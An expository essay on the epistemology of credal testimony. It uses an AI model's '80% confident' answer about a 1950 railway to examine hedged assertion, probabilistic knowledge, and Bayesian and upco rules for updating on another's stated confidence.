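# Credal testimony and how listeners should update on AI confidence reports

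## What it is to testify to a probability

A speaker gives credal testimony by reporting a degree of belief in a claim instead of asserting it outright. Doctors do this when they tell a patient how likely a diagnosis is, and AI assistants do it when they answer a user who asks how sure they are. Philosophers who study testimony ask what entitles a listener to believe what she hears. When the testimony is credal, they can also ask what she should do with the number.

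Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether a passenger railway served a certain town in 1950, and the assistant answers, "Yes, I'm 80% confident." The user has no old timetable to check. Should she now be 80% confident too? She may already doubt that it did because the town is small, or she may know that the assistant often gets railway history wrong.

### Testimony and credence

Testimony in the philosophers' sense does not need a courtroom. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* any ordinary telling counts. Narrower definitions exist, and the newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* reviews several. C. A. J. Coady required the speaker to have the competence or credentials to state the matter truly, which an assistant with a patchy grasp of railway history might lack. Jennifer Lackey split the notion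 in two. A speaker testifies when she reasonably intends to convey some information; separately, there is testimony for the hearer when the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying it. The hearer's half is the useful one here, since the user can take the answer as information about the town without first settling whether the assistant intends anything. (Someone could still deny that a program performs acts of communication at all.)

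A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Goodman collects the standard definitions in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, and most of them equate credence with a person's level of confidence that something is true. Ideally, a person's credences obey the laws of probability and determine which bets she finds fair. If her credence that the railway ran is 0.8, she would regard 80 pence as the fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it did.

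Philosophers disagree about what a credence is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish mentalists, who hold that credences are real psychological states that help to cause behaviour, from behaviourists, who hold that they are constructs a theorist derives from a person's choices. They argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean the mentalist kind, and that the evidence that models have such credences is inconclusive. This report therefore uses a neutral term, stated confidence, for the probability that a source gives in words or figures, whatever produced it. An assistant that says it is 80% confident has a stated confidence of 80%, whether or not it has a credence.

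Most theories of testimony have no obvious place for such an answer. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) takes as standard an assertion without a hedge such as "I'm pretty sure", and treats it as expressing full belief. Likewise, it treats accepting a statement as believing it without qualification. The reason it gives is that people find qualified beliefs hard to store, retrieve and revise as new information comes in. That seems fair for street directions, but it is a weaker reason when a user reads "80%" off a screen and can write it down.

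A common definition of testimony also kept the graded case out. Van Elswyk points out in *Hedged testimony* that many philosophers hold that only assertion can be testimony, and they class hedged statements as conjectures or something else short of assertion. This excludes much ordinary talk. In some settings, according to a measurement van Elswyk cites, people hedge once every fifteen seconds. The definition also excludes talk that listeners need, because without hedges a speaker who fell short of knowledge would have to keep quiet or pretend to know, and either would leave the listener worse off.

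Work on knowledge had the same slant towards full belief. Moss (2018) argues against this in *Probabilistic Knowledge*. On her account, a credence of 0.4 that it is raining can itself be knowledge.

### Two ways to hear the sentence

A listener can hear "I'm 80% confident" as a hedged claim about the railway or as a self-report about the speaker's state of mind. If it is a hedged claim, the number shows how strongly the speaker backs it.

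Context decides which, as van Elswyk shows by holding the reply fixed and changing the question. If someone asks "Which dog splooted?" (lay flat with its legs stretched out), the reply "I think the corgi splooted" is a hedged claim about the dog. If the question is "Which dog do you think splooted?", the same reply is an unhedged claim about the speaker's opinion. Similarly, in the railway case, "Did a passenger railway serve the town in 1950?" invites a hedged claim, while "How confident are you that a passenger railway served the town in 1950?" invites a self-report.

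We can test for the difference by checking which objections fit. Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, use the sentence "Jane probably left the party." If it answers "Who left the party?", a listener can object that only Jack left. If it answers "Who probably left the party?", the fitting objection is that Jane's leaving is highly improbable. In their terms, "probably" weakens the statement's force (the speaker's commitment to it) in the first conversation and is part of its content in the second. If the assistant has made a hedged claim, the user can object that the line closed to passengers in 1948. That objection doesn't work against a self-report, because an assistant could really have been 80% confident about a line that had closed. A better objection would be that the assistant gave 50% a minute earlier.

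In the example, the user asked about the railway and the answer begins with "Yes", so it is natural to hear a hedged claim about the railway. But the literal meaning of the words favors a report about the speaker. Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood, in *Confidence Reports*, start from the assumption that "confident" expresses a graded relation between a person and a proposition. On that analysis, the sentence mentions the speaker whatever the question was. Goodman suggests a way to reconcile the two readings by treating "I think" as a genuine report of the speaker's attitude, from which listeners infer the hedge because a better-placed speaker would have used something stronger. The same seems to apply to "I'm 80% confident".

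Goodman argues that "confident" does not ordinarily refer to subjective probability. If a coach expects Petra to win a race, we can ask how likely he thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it sounds wrong to ask how *confident* he is that Quinn will win, since he doesn't think Quinn will. However, Goodman also observes that when a speaker offers an opinion in answer to a question, listeners do not distinguish how confident she is from how likely she thinks her answer is. The assistant is answering a question, so the user can reasonably read its 80% as a probability.

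Moss's work raises another possibility, that the probability is part of what the speaker claims. According to *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical reading of her book, "The probability that P is .6" might have the plain content P with a degree of belief attached, or it might have a complex content, which can be represented as the set of all probability functions that give P the value 0.6. Moss takes the second option. The set is a theorist's device, and the speaker need not have it in mind, as the review of *Probabilistic Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. The choice affects what it means to agree with the assistant. If the content is that the railway ran, the user can agree with any degree of belief, whereas believing the probabilistic content means having a credence of 0.8 that it ran.

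### What the 80% might measure

Even a user who knows she has heard a hedged claim may not know what the number measures. It might be the source's credence, or the degree to which the source's evidence supports the claim, whether or not the source has responded to that evidence properly. It might also be a frequency, the share of such answers that turn out right.

An assistant's credence, the support its evidence gives a claim, and its track record can all differ. Suppose the assistant is relying on a 1948 timetable that lists the town's station, and that nine in ten of the stations in that timetable still had passenger trains in 1950. With nothing else to go on, the evidence supports the claim to degree 0.9. Suppose also that the assistant has a credence, and that it is 0.8, but only 65 of every hundred answers it has marked "80%" have been right. If it marks this answer "80%", it reports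 its credence exactly, but the figure is too low for the evidence and too high for its track record.

A source is calibrated if, at every level of probability it states, that proportion of its claims is true. If a calibrated assistant marks 200 answers "80%", for example, 160 of them should be right. Calibration alone does not show that a source separates true claims from false ones well. Keeling and Street point out that an engineer who only wants calibrated numbers need not care whether a credence lies behind them. They cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who noted that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

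People do seem to care about the match between confidence and accuracy when they judge one another. According to *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), earlier research found that listeners consider it alongside how often a speaker has been right. The question in that experimental paper's full title is whether confidence should match *evidence*, which is a different standard. A confident speaker who has excellent evidence but turns out to be wrong meets the evidence standard but not the accuracy one.

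### Trust by default or trust on evidence

Philosophers have long disputed how much reason a listener needs before she trusts a source. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that she needs reasons to think the source reliable, and that those reasons cannot rest on more testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument this way: this source tells me p; sources like it have generally been reliable about such things; so it is probably reliable now; so p. Anti-reductionists, who trace their view to Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe what she hears unless she has reason to doubt it. Reid's evidence was that children trust most before they have any experience to reason from. Reductionists reply that default trust would let people believe an anonymous blogger. Anti-reductionists point to the traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel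 and seems justified in believing his answer, though she knows next to nothing about him.

Neither position applies directly to a graded report. In the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the default rule is roughly that under normal conditions it is correct to accept an assertion unless one has special reasons to object. But "accept" there means believe outright, and it would be odd to believe an answer outright when its source claims only 80% confidence in it. An anti-reductionist therefore has to say what the default response to "80%" is. Van Elswyk derives one from a norm requiring speakers to occupy the epistemic position that their words signal. A reductionist has to say what counts as a good record. A good record for flat statements is a record of saying true things, but for graded reports it is less clear whether the listener should have checked that the claims were mostly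 true or that the numbers were right.

### From the answer to a credence

Probability theory offers a way to work out the listener's response that does not begin from trust. Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, treat the fact that a speaker has testified as a piece of evidence and have the listener update her credence on it by Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Write *h* for the claim that the railway ran and *e* for the assistant's answer. Then

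$$\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)} \times \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the listener's odds before she hears the answer. The one next to it is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the answer is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives her new odds. (Jäger and Shackel use the same two ratios upside down, which makes no difference to the result.)

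Suppose the user starts with a credence of 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, because few towns of that size had a station. She judges that the assistant would give exactly this answer 30% of the time if the railway ran and 10% of the time if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. Her new odds are 1 to 1, so her credence rises to 0.5. A second user, who starts at 0.6 and judges the assistant in the same way, moves from odds of 3 to 2 to odds of 9 to 2, or a credence of about 0.82. The same answer leaves one user well below 0.8 and the other slightly above it. The assistant's figure of 80% affects each user's credence only through her view of how likely the assistant is to give that answer if the railway ran and if it didn't.

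The first user could simply defer to the assistant, dropping her own credence of 0.25 and adopting its stated probability of 0.8. Or she could weigh the answer as evidence, as in the calculation, and end at 0.5. She could also recalibrate the number using the assistant's track record, meaning its past reports and how the claims turned out. If 65% of its "80%" answers have been true, she replaces 0.8 with 0.65. She doesn't need to know what produced the number to do this.

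So one answer can leave the same user at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.65. The responses can overlap, since a user who has corrected the figure to 0.65 still knows that the town was small. To use that fact, she has to work out whether the assistant had already taken it into account.

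## Does a speaker's degree of belief pass to the listener?

Many philosophers think of telling as handing on knowledge. If a man who has just walked past the bakery knows that it is shut and tells his neighbour, then she knows it too. Jäger and Shackel trace this view through several decades of work. J. L. Austin held that we can know things at second hand on the word of an authority, and Michael Welbourne held that knowledge can travel down a chain of authorities. An authority in this sense need not be an expert. Someone sitting by the window is an authority on whether the sun is out.

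Jäger and Shackel find two claims in the picture. One is that a speaker's knowledge is enough: if she knows something and tells it to a listener who has no undefeated reason to doubt it, she puts the listener in a position to know it. The other is that someone's knowledge is necessary: testimony can put a listener in a position to know only if the speaker, or somebody further back in the chain, knew. (A listener is in a position to know something if she would know it by believing it on the grounds she has. She can have such grounds and stubbornly refuse to believe.)

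If the assistant is only 80% confident that the railway ran, it presumably doesn't know that the railway ran, so it can't pass that knowledge on to the user. It might still give her support for a guarded opinion, or it might pass on its 80% confidence.

### The speaker's position as a ceiling

Van Elswyk develops the idea of support for a guarded opinion, and he begins by asking what benefit explains why hedging persists. A habit of speech lasts only if speakers and listeners both gain from it. That rules out the explanation that people hedge to protect their reputations, since listeners gain nothing from that and would have some reason to suspect deception. It would also be odd to protect a reputation with words like "probably" and "I think", which concern evidence and attitudes, when a speaker who only wants to protect herself can say "You didn't hear this from me".

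His own answer is that speakers hedge to warn listeners of what he calls positional risk, the risk that a listener will form an inaccurate opinion because the speaker's epistemic position is weak. A listener who believes an honest speaker will be right if the speaker knows that the railway ran, but may well be wrong if the speaker is guessing. A hedge lets the listener adjust her response to the strength of the speaker's position.

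Such warnings help only if speakers mostly give them truthfully, and van Elswyk thinks a social norm keeps them truthful. His "positional norm" allows a speaker to use a declarative sentence only if she is in the epistemic position she signals by using it. Someone who says flatly that the railway ran signals that she knows it, so she must know it. Someone who says it probably ran need only be in a position where that is probable. Under the norm, a speaker may signal a weaker position than she has but not a stronger one, and she may not signal support for a claim when her position supports its denial.

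Because listeners can presume that speakers comply, they can presume that a speaker is at least as well placed as she signals, but not that she is better placed. So testimony, taken alone, warrants a response no stronger than the position signalled. A listener who hears "It is possible that the corgi splooted" should not simply believe that it did, whereas "The corgi splooted, I believe" seems to be enough for belief. Van Elswyk explains this limit in terms of transmission. The speaker passes on her warrant for a particular attitude, and a listener in her place, with her evidence, could not reasonably have held a stronger one.

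The same ceiling limits how far a listener can pass questions back. If she repeats "probably" to a friend and the friend asks why, she can refer him to the original speaker. If she has upgraded the claim to a flat one, she has to defend the upgrade herself. (Whether an AI system is subject to norms of this kind is a further question.)

The words "taken alone" matter because the listener may have other evidence. In van Elswyk's example, a speaker habitually says "probably" about things she knows. A listener familiar with the habit can combine it with the testimony and take herself to know what the speaker called probable. Other evidence can also lower the listener's confidence, for example when the speaker's manner is a little suspicious, but not enough to make her word worthless.

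Speakers can take advantage of being allowed to understate. Someone who knows the answer to a political question may say "I think" to avoid annoying a touchy relative. She breaks no positional norm, since knowing something involves thinking it, and she is very unlikely to be caught. The relative is worse off, because her testimony supports a weaker opinion than it could have.

Van Elswyk's account depends on an empirical claim about which norms people follow, and he notes that researchers have tested the norm for flat assertions (assert only what you know) much more carefully than any norm for hedges. The norm he proposes is also meant to ensure that the speaker has warrant, but as he first states it, she only has to *occupy* the position she signals. A speaker who is 80% confident out of wishful thinking meets that requirement, yet she has no good grounds to pass on. Elsewhere he writes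 as though she must be *warranted* in occupying the position. That would solve the problem, but it demands much more of speakers than sincerity.

The ceiling is also hard to apply to numbers. Knowing, thinking and finding possible fall into a rough order of strength, but credences don't clearly do so. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that the railway ran is less confident that it ran than someone with 0.8, but more confident that it didn't. A credence of 0.1 is close to believing that it didn't run, so it isn't a cautious version of 0.8. Van Elswyk's remarks on probability words suggest a better rule. He proposes that when a speaker hedges with "probably", the listener is warranted in adjusting her credence to match the word, which on the theory he borrows means a credence above 0.5. By the same reasoning, "80%" would warrant a credence of exactly 0.8.

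### Handing on probabilistic knowledge

On van Elswyk's account, a speaker who hedges lacks knowledge. Moss argues that a credence of 0.8 can itself be knowledge, so the hedging speaker may have knowledge after all. The traditional picture might then need no change, because the assistant would know something probabilistic and the user would come to know the same thing.

Moss's claim is more radical than the claim that people can know facts about probabilities, as MacFarlane (2019) explains in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*. For Moss, believing that it is likely to snow is having a high credence that it will snow. It is not a belief that the objective chance of snow is high, that snow is frequent in weeks like this one, that a certain body of evidence supports snow, or that somebody is confident it will snow.

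One attraction of this view is that it lets us distinguish credences that are merely justified from credences that are knowledge. Suppose 60% of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence to avoid paying. The organisers seem justified in having a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, an arbitrary member of the crowd, did so, but it would be wrong to hold him liable on that basis. Moss's explanation is that they don't *know* he is 0.6 likely to have done it, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic.

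Greco's *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss* describes a model of how a speaker could pass on such knowledge, which Moss had earlier called "package delivery". The speaker asserts the content she believes, and a listener who believes her comes to believe it too. We can represent an unsettled listener's opinion by a set of probability functions, one for each assignment of probabilities that she hasn't ruled out. When she accepts "It will probably rain", she discards every function on which rain isn't probable. If the user accepts "80%" in this way, she keeps only the functions that give the railway a probability of 0.8.

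This works well for a user who had no settled view. But if she already had a credence of exactly 0.25, every function in her set gives 0.25, so discarding those that don't give 0.8 would leave her with none. To accept the assistant's figure, she would have to revise her opinion. The model describes what accepting the figure would amount to, but doesn't determine whether she should accept it.

The most serious objection to probabilistic knowledge is that knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know something untrue. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the worry with a restaurant that is in fact either to the left or to the right. It is unclear in what sense it could be true that the restaurant is *probably* to the left.

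MacFarlane sets out a version of an objection that Moss considers. Suppose you have checked that a coin is fair and flipped it, but haven't looked at the result. You seem to know that it is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. But it landed either heads or tails. If it landed tails, there is no chance that it landed heads. If it landed heads, then heads is certain. Either way, it is not 0.5 likely that the coin landed heads, so you can't know that it is.

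Moss's reply starts from a deflationary account of truth, on which calling a probabilistic claim true adds nothing to making the claim. If you think it 80% likely that the railway ran, you can also say it is true that this is 80% likely. Greco compares this to how expressivists in ethics explain calling moral judgements true. Moss thinks the coin argument depends on an ambiguity in "either heads or tails". You are certain that the coin landed one way or the other, but the argument requires that either heads is certain or tails is certain, which is false before you look.

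MacFarlane thinks this is the right response to the argument, but that it leaves a difficulty. When you look at the coin, you will become certain of heads or of tails, and it seems that you will then have knowledge. Either way, you will reject the claim that heads is 0.5 likely. So if you say now that you know heads is 0.5 likely, you have to say that your better-informed future self will be wrong. MacFarlane's own theory avoids this by making truth relative to a perspective. Moss rejects relative truth. She allows that a criminal may be justified in believing that James Bond is probably in London, but she counts the content of that belief as false if Bond isn't there.

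The difficulty carries over to testimony. Suppose the user has found a closure notice from 1948 that the assistant has never seen. She is certain that no passenger train ran in 1950, so she must deny that it is 80% likely that one did. She must therefore also deny that the assistant knows this, however well it reasoned. MacFarlane observes that, in general, you can't believe that someone knows a probabilistic content without believing that content yourself. This makes probabilistic knowledge a poor guide for a listener deciding whether to adopt a number. She can't first establish that the assistant knows it is 80% likely and then adopt 0.8, because she would have to accept 0.8 to grant that the assistant knows it.

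Other critics doubt that Moss's reply succeeds even against the original objection. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, which its author calls unfinished, splits the argument into two separate cases, so that no ambiguous "or" appears in its premises, and finds no answer that fits Moss's other commitments. It holds that credences are more or less accurate, but never true or false. Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, grants that the deflationary answer works formally but argues that it leaves Moss exposed to a sceptical argument about lotteries. Thilo holds one of 1,000 lottery tickets and believes that he has probably lost. If he knew this, he should be able to know that it is not the case that he has certainly won, and he can't know that from the odds alone. Moss responds that the possibility of a win undermines his knowledge only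 in contexts where that possibility is relevant, and that in most ordinary contexts it isn't. Schimmelpfennig objects that people who buy lottery tickets think about winning quite often, so the knowledge would be rare and unstable, and proposes tying the truth of probabilistic beliefs to objective chances.

This dispute matters for credal testimony because many reported probabilities are based on statistics. If the assistant knows only that nine in ten of the stations in an old timetable still had trains in 1950, it is in much the same situation as Thilo or the rodeo's organisers. It could have an excellent reason for a credence of 0.9 and still perhaps lack probabilistic knowledge.

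That need not trouble the user much, since a well-supported 0.9 is worth having whether or not it counts as knowledge.

### When the listener already has a view

Jäger and Shackel focus on the fact that listeners usually have opinions of their own, which the idea of handing on belief leaves out. They assume that knowing something requires a credence at or above some threshold, *k*. Suppose a speaker's knowledge were both necessary and sufficient for the listener to gain knowledge from her testimony. Then, in the simple case where speaker and listener share a threshold and the speaker is not relaying someone else's testimony, her credence would reach *k* if and only if the listener's credence did after hearing her. Jäger and Shackel call this the Parity Requirement, and argue that a listener who follows Bayes' rule can end up below *k* when the speaker is at or above it, or the reverse.

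Let *b* be the listener's odds against the claim before she hears the testimony, so that *b* = 3 for a user with a credence of 0.25. To bring in the speaker's credence, *q*, they suppose that a listener who regards the speaker as an authority treats *q* as the speaker's hit rate, meaning the probability that she would testify to the claim if it were true. They also suppose that the speaker would be equally reliable if the claim were false, so that her probability of wrongly testifying to it is 1 − *q*. The likelihood ratio is then *q*/(1 − *q*), and the listener's new credence is

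$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{q}{q + b(1-q)}$$

The listener multiplies her own odds by the speaker's, which gives the formula the same form as a rule called upco. If she starts out evenly divided, *b* is 1 and the formula gives *q*, the speaker's credence. She also ends up with the speaker's credence if the speaker is completely certain. Otherwise, her earlier opinion moves the result above or below *q*.

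Suppose the threshold for knowledge is 4/5 and the listener is doubtful, with *b* = 5, or a credence of 1/6. A speaker whose credence is exactly 4/5 may know the claim, but her testimony raises the listener's credence only to 4/9. Raising it to 4/5 requires a likelihood ratio of at least 20, so the speaker's credence must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95. A speaker whose credence is between 4/5 and 20/21 can therefore know a claim and assert it without raising a rational listener's credence enough for the listener to know it too.

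Now suppose that the speaker's credence is only 3/5 and that the listener already leans towards the claim, with *b* = 3/8, or a credence of 8/11 (about 0.73). Neither of them reaches the threshold. After the testimony, the listener's credence is

$$\frac{3/5}{3/5 + (3/8)(2/5)} = \frac{0.6}{0.75} = \frac{4}{5}$$

If the listener meets the other conditions for knowledge, she knows something that nobody earlier in the chain knew. Jäger and Shackel conclude that the speaker's knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for the listener's knowledge.

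A defender of the traditional view might answer that it doesn't apply to the doubtful listener, because her doubt is the kind of reason that blocks testimony. Jäger and Shackel reply that a low credence need not come from such a reason. Most people have no evidence against the claim that glass is mostly empty space, but they find it improbable because glass seems solid. This reply seems right for some listeners, though "it seems solid" could itself count as a reason. A doubt based on good evidence would also be harder to set aside.

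Someone could also set the threshold at 1, so that only certainty is enough. A speaker who is certain can still make the listener certain, but only if the listener regards the speaker as infallible. Human speakers are fallible, and a listener who allows for even a slight chance of error will stop short of 1. By that standard, people would hardly ever gain knowledge from one another.

### Is a stated confidence a hit rate?

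Both calculations treat the speaker's credence as her hit rate, but these are different quantities. When the assistant says it is 80% confident, it gives a probability that the railway ran. Its hit rate is how often it says a railway ran, among towns where one did. Jäger and Shackel connect the two by noting that a speaker with a credence of 3/4 thinks she has a 3/4 chance of being right. They propose that a listener who treats her as an authority has already assigned her roughly that chance. They compare their assumption about errors to using a blood test's sensitivity (how often it detects a disease in people who have it) to estimate its specificity (how often it clears people who don't). They accept that the assumption fails for biased speakers, and say they need it to hold only in some paradigm cases.

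The formula can fail for an unbiased speaker too. Suppose that of 1,000 towns like the one in question, 250 had a passenger railway in 1950, which is why the user starts at 0.25. The assistant answers "Yes, I'm 80% confident" for 100 of these towns and is right in 80 cases, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. It gives this answer for 80 of the 250 towns with a railway (32%) and 20 of the 750 without one (about 2.7%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 12, which moves the user from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 4 to 1, or a credence of 0.8. With *q* = 0.8 and *b* = 3, the formula gives only 0.57, because the assistant's 80% already reflected how rare railways were in such towns and the formula counts their rarity again.

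The formula would have been right if the assistant had started from even odds and its evidence had been separate from the user's. Then *q*/(1 − *q*) would measure only the weight of the assistant's evidence.

The error is larger for questions with many possible answers. Suppose the user asks when the line closed and considers 50 years equally likely, so her odds against each are 49 to 1. The assistant names the right year 80% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other years. If it says 1948, the formula puts her credence in that year below 8%. But if the line closed in some other year, the assistant had only about a 0.4% chance of naming 1948 (a 20% chance of error divided among 49 wrong years). When she takes that into account, her credence should be 80%.

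If we drop the premise, the listener has to judge the likelihood ratio for herself. With a threshold of 4/5, the doubtful listener still needs a ratio of at least 20, while the listener who starts at 8/11 needs only 1.5. Neither requirement depends on the speaker's credence. If the doubtful listener reasonably judges the ratio to be 10, she ends at 2/3, below the threshold, even if the speaker knows the proposition is true. So the traditional claims still don't hold in general, provided that some reasonable listeners judge speakers in these ways.

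Without the premise, though, Jäger and Shackel cannot show that a listener *should* end up with a different credence from the speaker's. In the example of the 1,000 towns, a user who applies Bayes' rule ends up with exactly the assistant's credence of 0.8. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee the Parity Requirement, but calling the two inconsistent, as Jäger and Shackel do, is too strong.

Jäger and Shackel themselves drop the premise that a speaker's hit rate stands for her credence when they discuss a case from Jennifer Lackey. She imagined a creationist teacher who dutifully teaches evolution without believing it, and whose pupils seem to gain knowledge from her. If the pupils don't know she disbelieves it, Jäger and Shackel can say that they overestimate her credence. But Jäger and Shackel add that pupils who do know can still learn from her if they think she reports the science reliably,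 and that for these pupils the hit rate no longer stands for her credence. The pupils become confident of something the teacher disbelieves, so they cannot have received their confidence from her.

### What the speaker's word can support

The transmission picture holds up best as an account of support. A user can reasonably have a credence of 0.8 because the assistant has good grounds for that figure, even if she never sees them, just as the neighbour can rely on someone else's walk past the bakery. The credence itself can also transfer exactly, but only if the listener has no settled view of her own or takes the source's figure to outweigh or already include what she knew.

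Van Elswyk's ceiling also holds, but it limits only the confidence that the speaker's word supports by itself. The listener who goes from 8/11 to 4/5 after hearing from a speaker at 3/5 ends up more confident than the speaker signalled, and van Elswyk's proviso allows this if her 8/11 came from other evidence. If the 8/11 was only a hunch, the arithmetic is the same, but her 4/5 is no better founded than the hunch was.

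## Treating the report as evidence and adding one's own

A listener with her own evidence needs a way to combine it with the source's reported credence. The standard Bayesian method is to condition on the report, which means treating it as evidence and updating by Bayes' rule. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) take this to be correct for anyone who already has the credences that conditioning requires.

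A reported confidence level has no fixed value as evidence, because the update depends on how likely that source was to report it. For example, a film critic's praise can be a reason to avoid a film if the listener usually dislikes what that critic likes. Easwaran and colleagues cover such "anti-experts" with a formula that treats the source's confidence in a claim as evidence against the claim.

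### What "80%" is worth

Suppose the assistant has answered 1,000 questions about whether a railway served some town, and the right answer was yes for 500. It said "Yes, I'm 80% confident" 100 times and was right 80 times, so it is calibrated at that level. It gave that answer for 80 of the 500 towns with a railway (16%) and for 20 of the 500 without one (4%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which matches the assistant's reported odds of 4 to 1. The two always match when a source is calibrated and half the claims are true.

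Another user would have been evenly divided, except that her grandmother grew up in the town and remembers everyone travelling by bus. That lowers the user's credence to 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The assistant has no access to the grandmother's memories. When it reports 80%, the user multiplies her odds by 4, which brings her credence to 0.5.

A second user also starts at 0.2, but her reason is that the town was tiny and only a fifth of towns that size had a railway. The assistant already took the town's size into account. If it is also calibrated for tiny towns, she should move all the way to 0.8.

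Both users follow Bayes' rule, but the second user's likelihood ratio is 16, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 4 to 1. The ratio is higher because the assistant needed stronger evidence to reach 80% for a tiny town than for an average one.

Easwaran and colleagues describe the same situation with two people who share everything they know and agree on a credence. One of them then learns more, while the other learns nothing new. When the first reports a new credence, the second should simply adopt it, because the first has all of the second's evidence and more.

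The first user's calculation requires her evidence to be independent of the assistant's both if the railway ran and if it didn't. In each case, the grandmother's memory must make the assistant's answer no more or less probable. The memory and the answer can still be related overall, because both depend on whether there was a railway. Someone who hears about the buses should therefore expect a lower figure from the assistant.

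A user who doesn't know what the assistant has already considered can tell it about her grandmother and ask again. If the assistant weighs this information properly, its next figure will account for it, so she shouldn't adjust for it again.

### The base rate, counted twice

In the first example, half of the claims were true, but this proportion, known as the base rate, is usually different. Suppose that 70% of the towns people ask about had a railway, perhaps because people tend to ask about towns where they have seen an old station. The assistant is still calibrated, so when it says "80%" it is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, it now says "80%" for 80 of the 700 towns with a railway (about 11.4%) and 20 of the 300 without one (about 6.7%). The likelihood ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.7.

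The ratio falls because the base rate already accounts for much of the assistant's 80%. A user who knew only the base rate would already be at 0.7, and the answer raises her credence only from 0.7 to 0.8. If she treats "80%" as a likelihood ratio of 4, she multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by 4 and ends at about 0.90. She has then counted the fact that most of these towns had a railway twice, because the assistant already used it to arrive at its figure. Jäger and Shackel's formula also counts the base rate twice for towns where railways were rare, but there it makes the listener's credence too low.

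In general, if *q* is the stated probability of a calibrated source and *d* is the base rate, then

$$\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

The first fraction is the source's odds. The second removes the part of those odds that came from the base rate. When *d* is 0.5, the second fraction is 1, and the source's odds equal the likelihood ratio.

If the base rate is 0.7 and the assistant says "60%", its answer is evidence against the railway, even though 60% means the railway is more likely than not, because something about this town must have brought the figure down. Easwaran and colleagues use the term "break-even" point for the figure at which a report is evidence neither way. In their example, three friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach, and they all know that it is sunny 80% of the time. If two of them say they are 80% confident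 of sunshine on Saturday, the third has learned nothing about Saturday. But if each of the two says 90% after checking separate forecasts, the third should go from 0.8 to about 0.95. Without the correction for what they all knew already, she would reach 0.997.

The break-even point can also move because a source is biased. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a fan of the Los Angeles Clippers, a basketball team, who is always too hopeful about the next game. If he says 60% whatever the team's chances, a listener can set the fan's break-even point at 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as in the beach example, but the friends there were right to start from 80%, whereas the fan's starting point is a mistake.

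A user with independent evidence can avoid the double counting by doing the calculation in the other order. She starts with the calibrated assistant's odds of 4 to 1, which already include the base rate, and then adjusts them only for evidence the assistant didn't have. The first user's evidence is her grandmother's memory, which divides the odds by 4, so she ends at a probability of 0.5 whether the base rate is 50% or 70%. This is often easier, because she has to judge only the strength of her own evidence, not how much of the assistant's figure came from the base rate.

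### Multiplying odds or splitting the difference

Conditioning requires a listener to have a view about every figure a source might give, and few people do. Philosophers have therefore looked for simple rules that combine the listener's probability with the source's to produce a new one.

The most familiar rule is to split the difference. If the user's credence is 0.6 and the assistant reports 0.8, she moves to 0.7. She can also take a weighted average, giving more weight to whichever of them she thinks is the better judge.

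Easwaran and colleagues propose upco instead. If the listener's credence is *p* and the source's stated probability is *q*, her new credence is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

Upco is equivalent to multiplying the listener's odds by the source's odds. If the user's credence is 0.6 and the assistant's is 0.8, their odds are 3 to 2 and 4 to 1. The product is 6 to 1, or a credence of about 0.86, which is higher than the assistant's figure, whereas averaging would put the user below it. Easwaran and colleagues trace the formula to an article on testimony that George Boole published in 1857.

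"Updating on the Credences of Others" defends upco on the grounds that it gives the same answer as conditioning when the listener has certain expectations about the source, but doesn't claim that it is always right. Suppose the source rounds its credence to the nearest tenth. If the claim is true, the listener expects each report with a probability proportional to the number reported, so "80%" has a probability of 8/55 and "20%" has a probability of 2/55. If the claim is false, these two probabilities are swapped. The likelihood ratio for "80%" is therefore 4, the same ratio that upco uses.

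Upco can also agree with conditioning when the listener has other expectations, as long as she thinks a report of *q* is *q*/(1 − *q*) times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false. For example, she might expect the source to nearly always report something close to 50%. She should expect this ratio from a source that is calibrated on questions whose answers are "yes" half the time. Upco therefore works in the first railway example but gives the wrong answer when the base rate is 70%, unless the listener makes the correction described above.

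Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, defend upco differently, by showing when it gives a listener the benefit of evidence she never sees. Suppose you and a friend want to know how biased a coin is, and you both start out treating every possible bias as equally likely. You each toss it 20 times in private. You get 5 heads and your friend gets 15, so you favor a bias towards tails and your friend favors one towards heads. Averaging the two opinions gives a curve with two humps, as though the coin were probably biased one way or the other. Multiplying them, as upco does, gives exactly the opinion you would have had after seeing all 40 tosses, 20 of them heads, with a fair coin as the most likely possibility.

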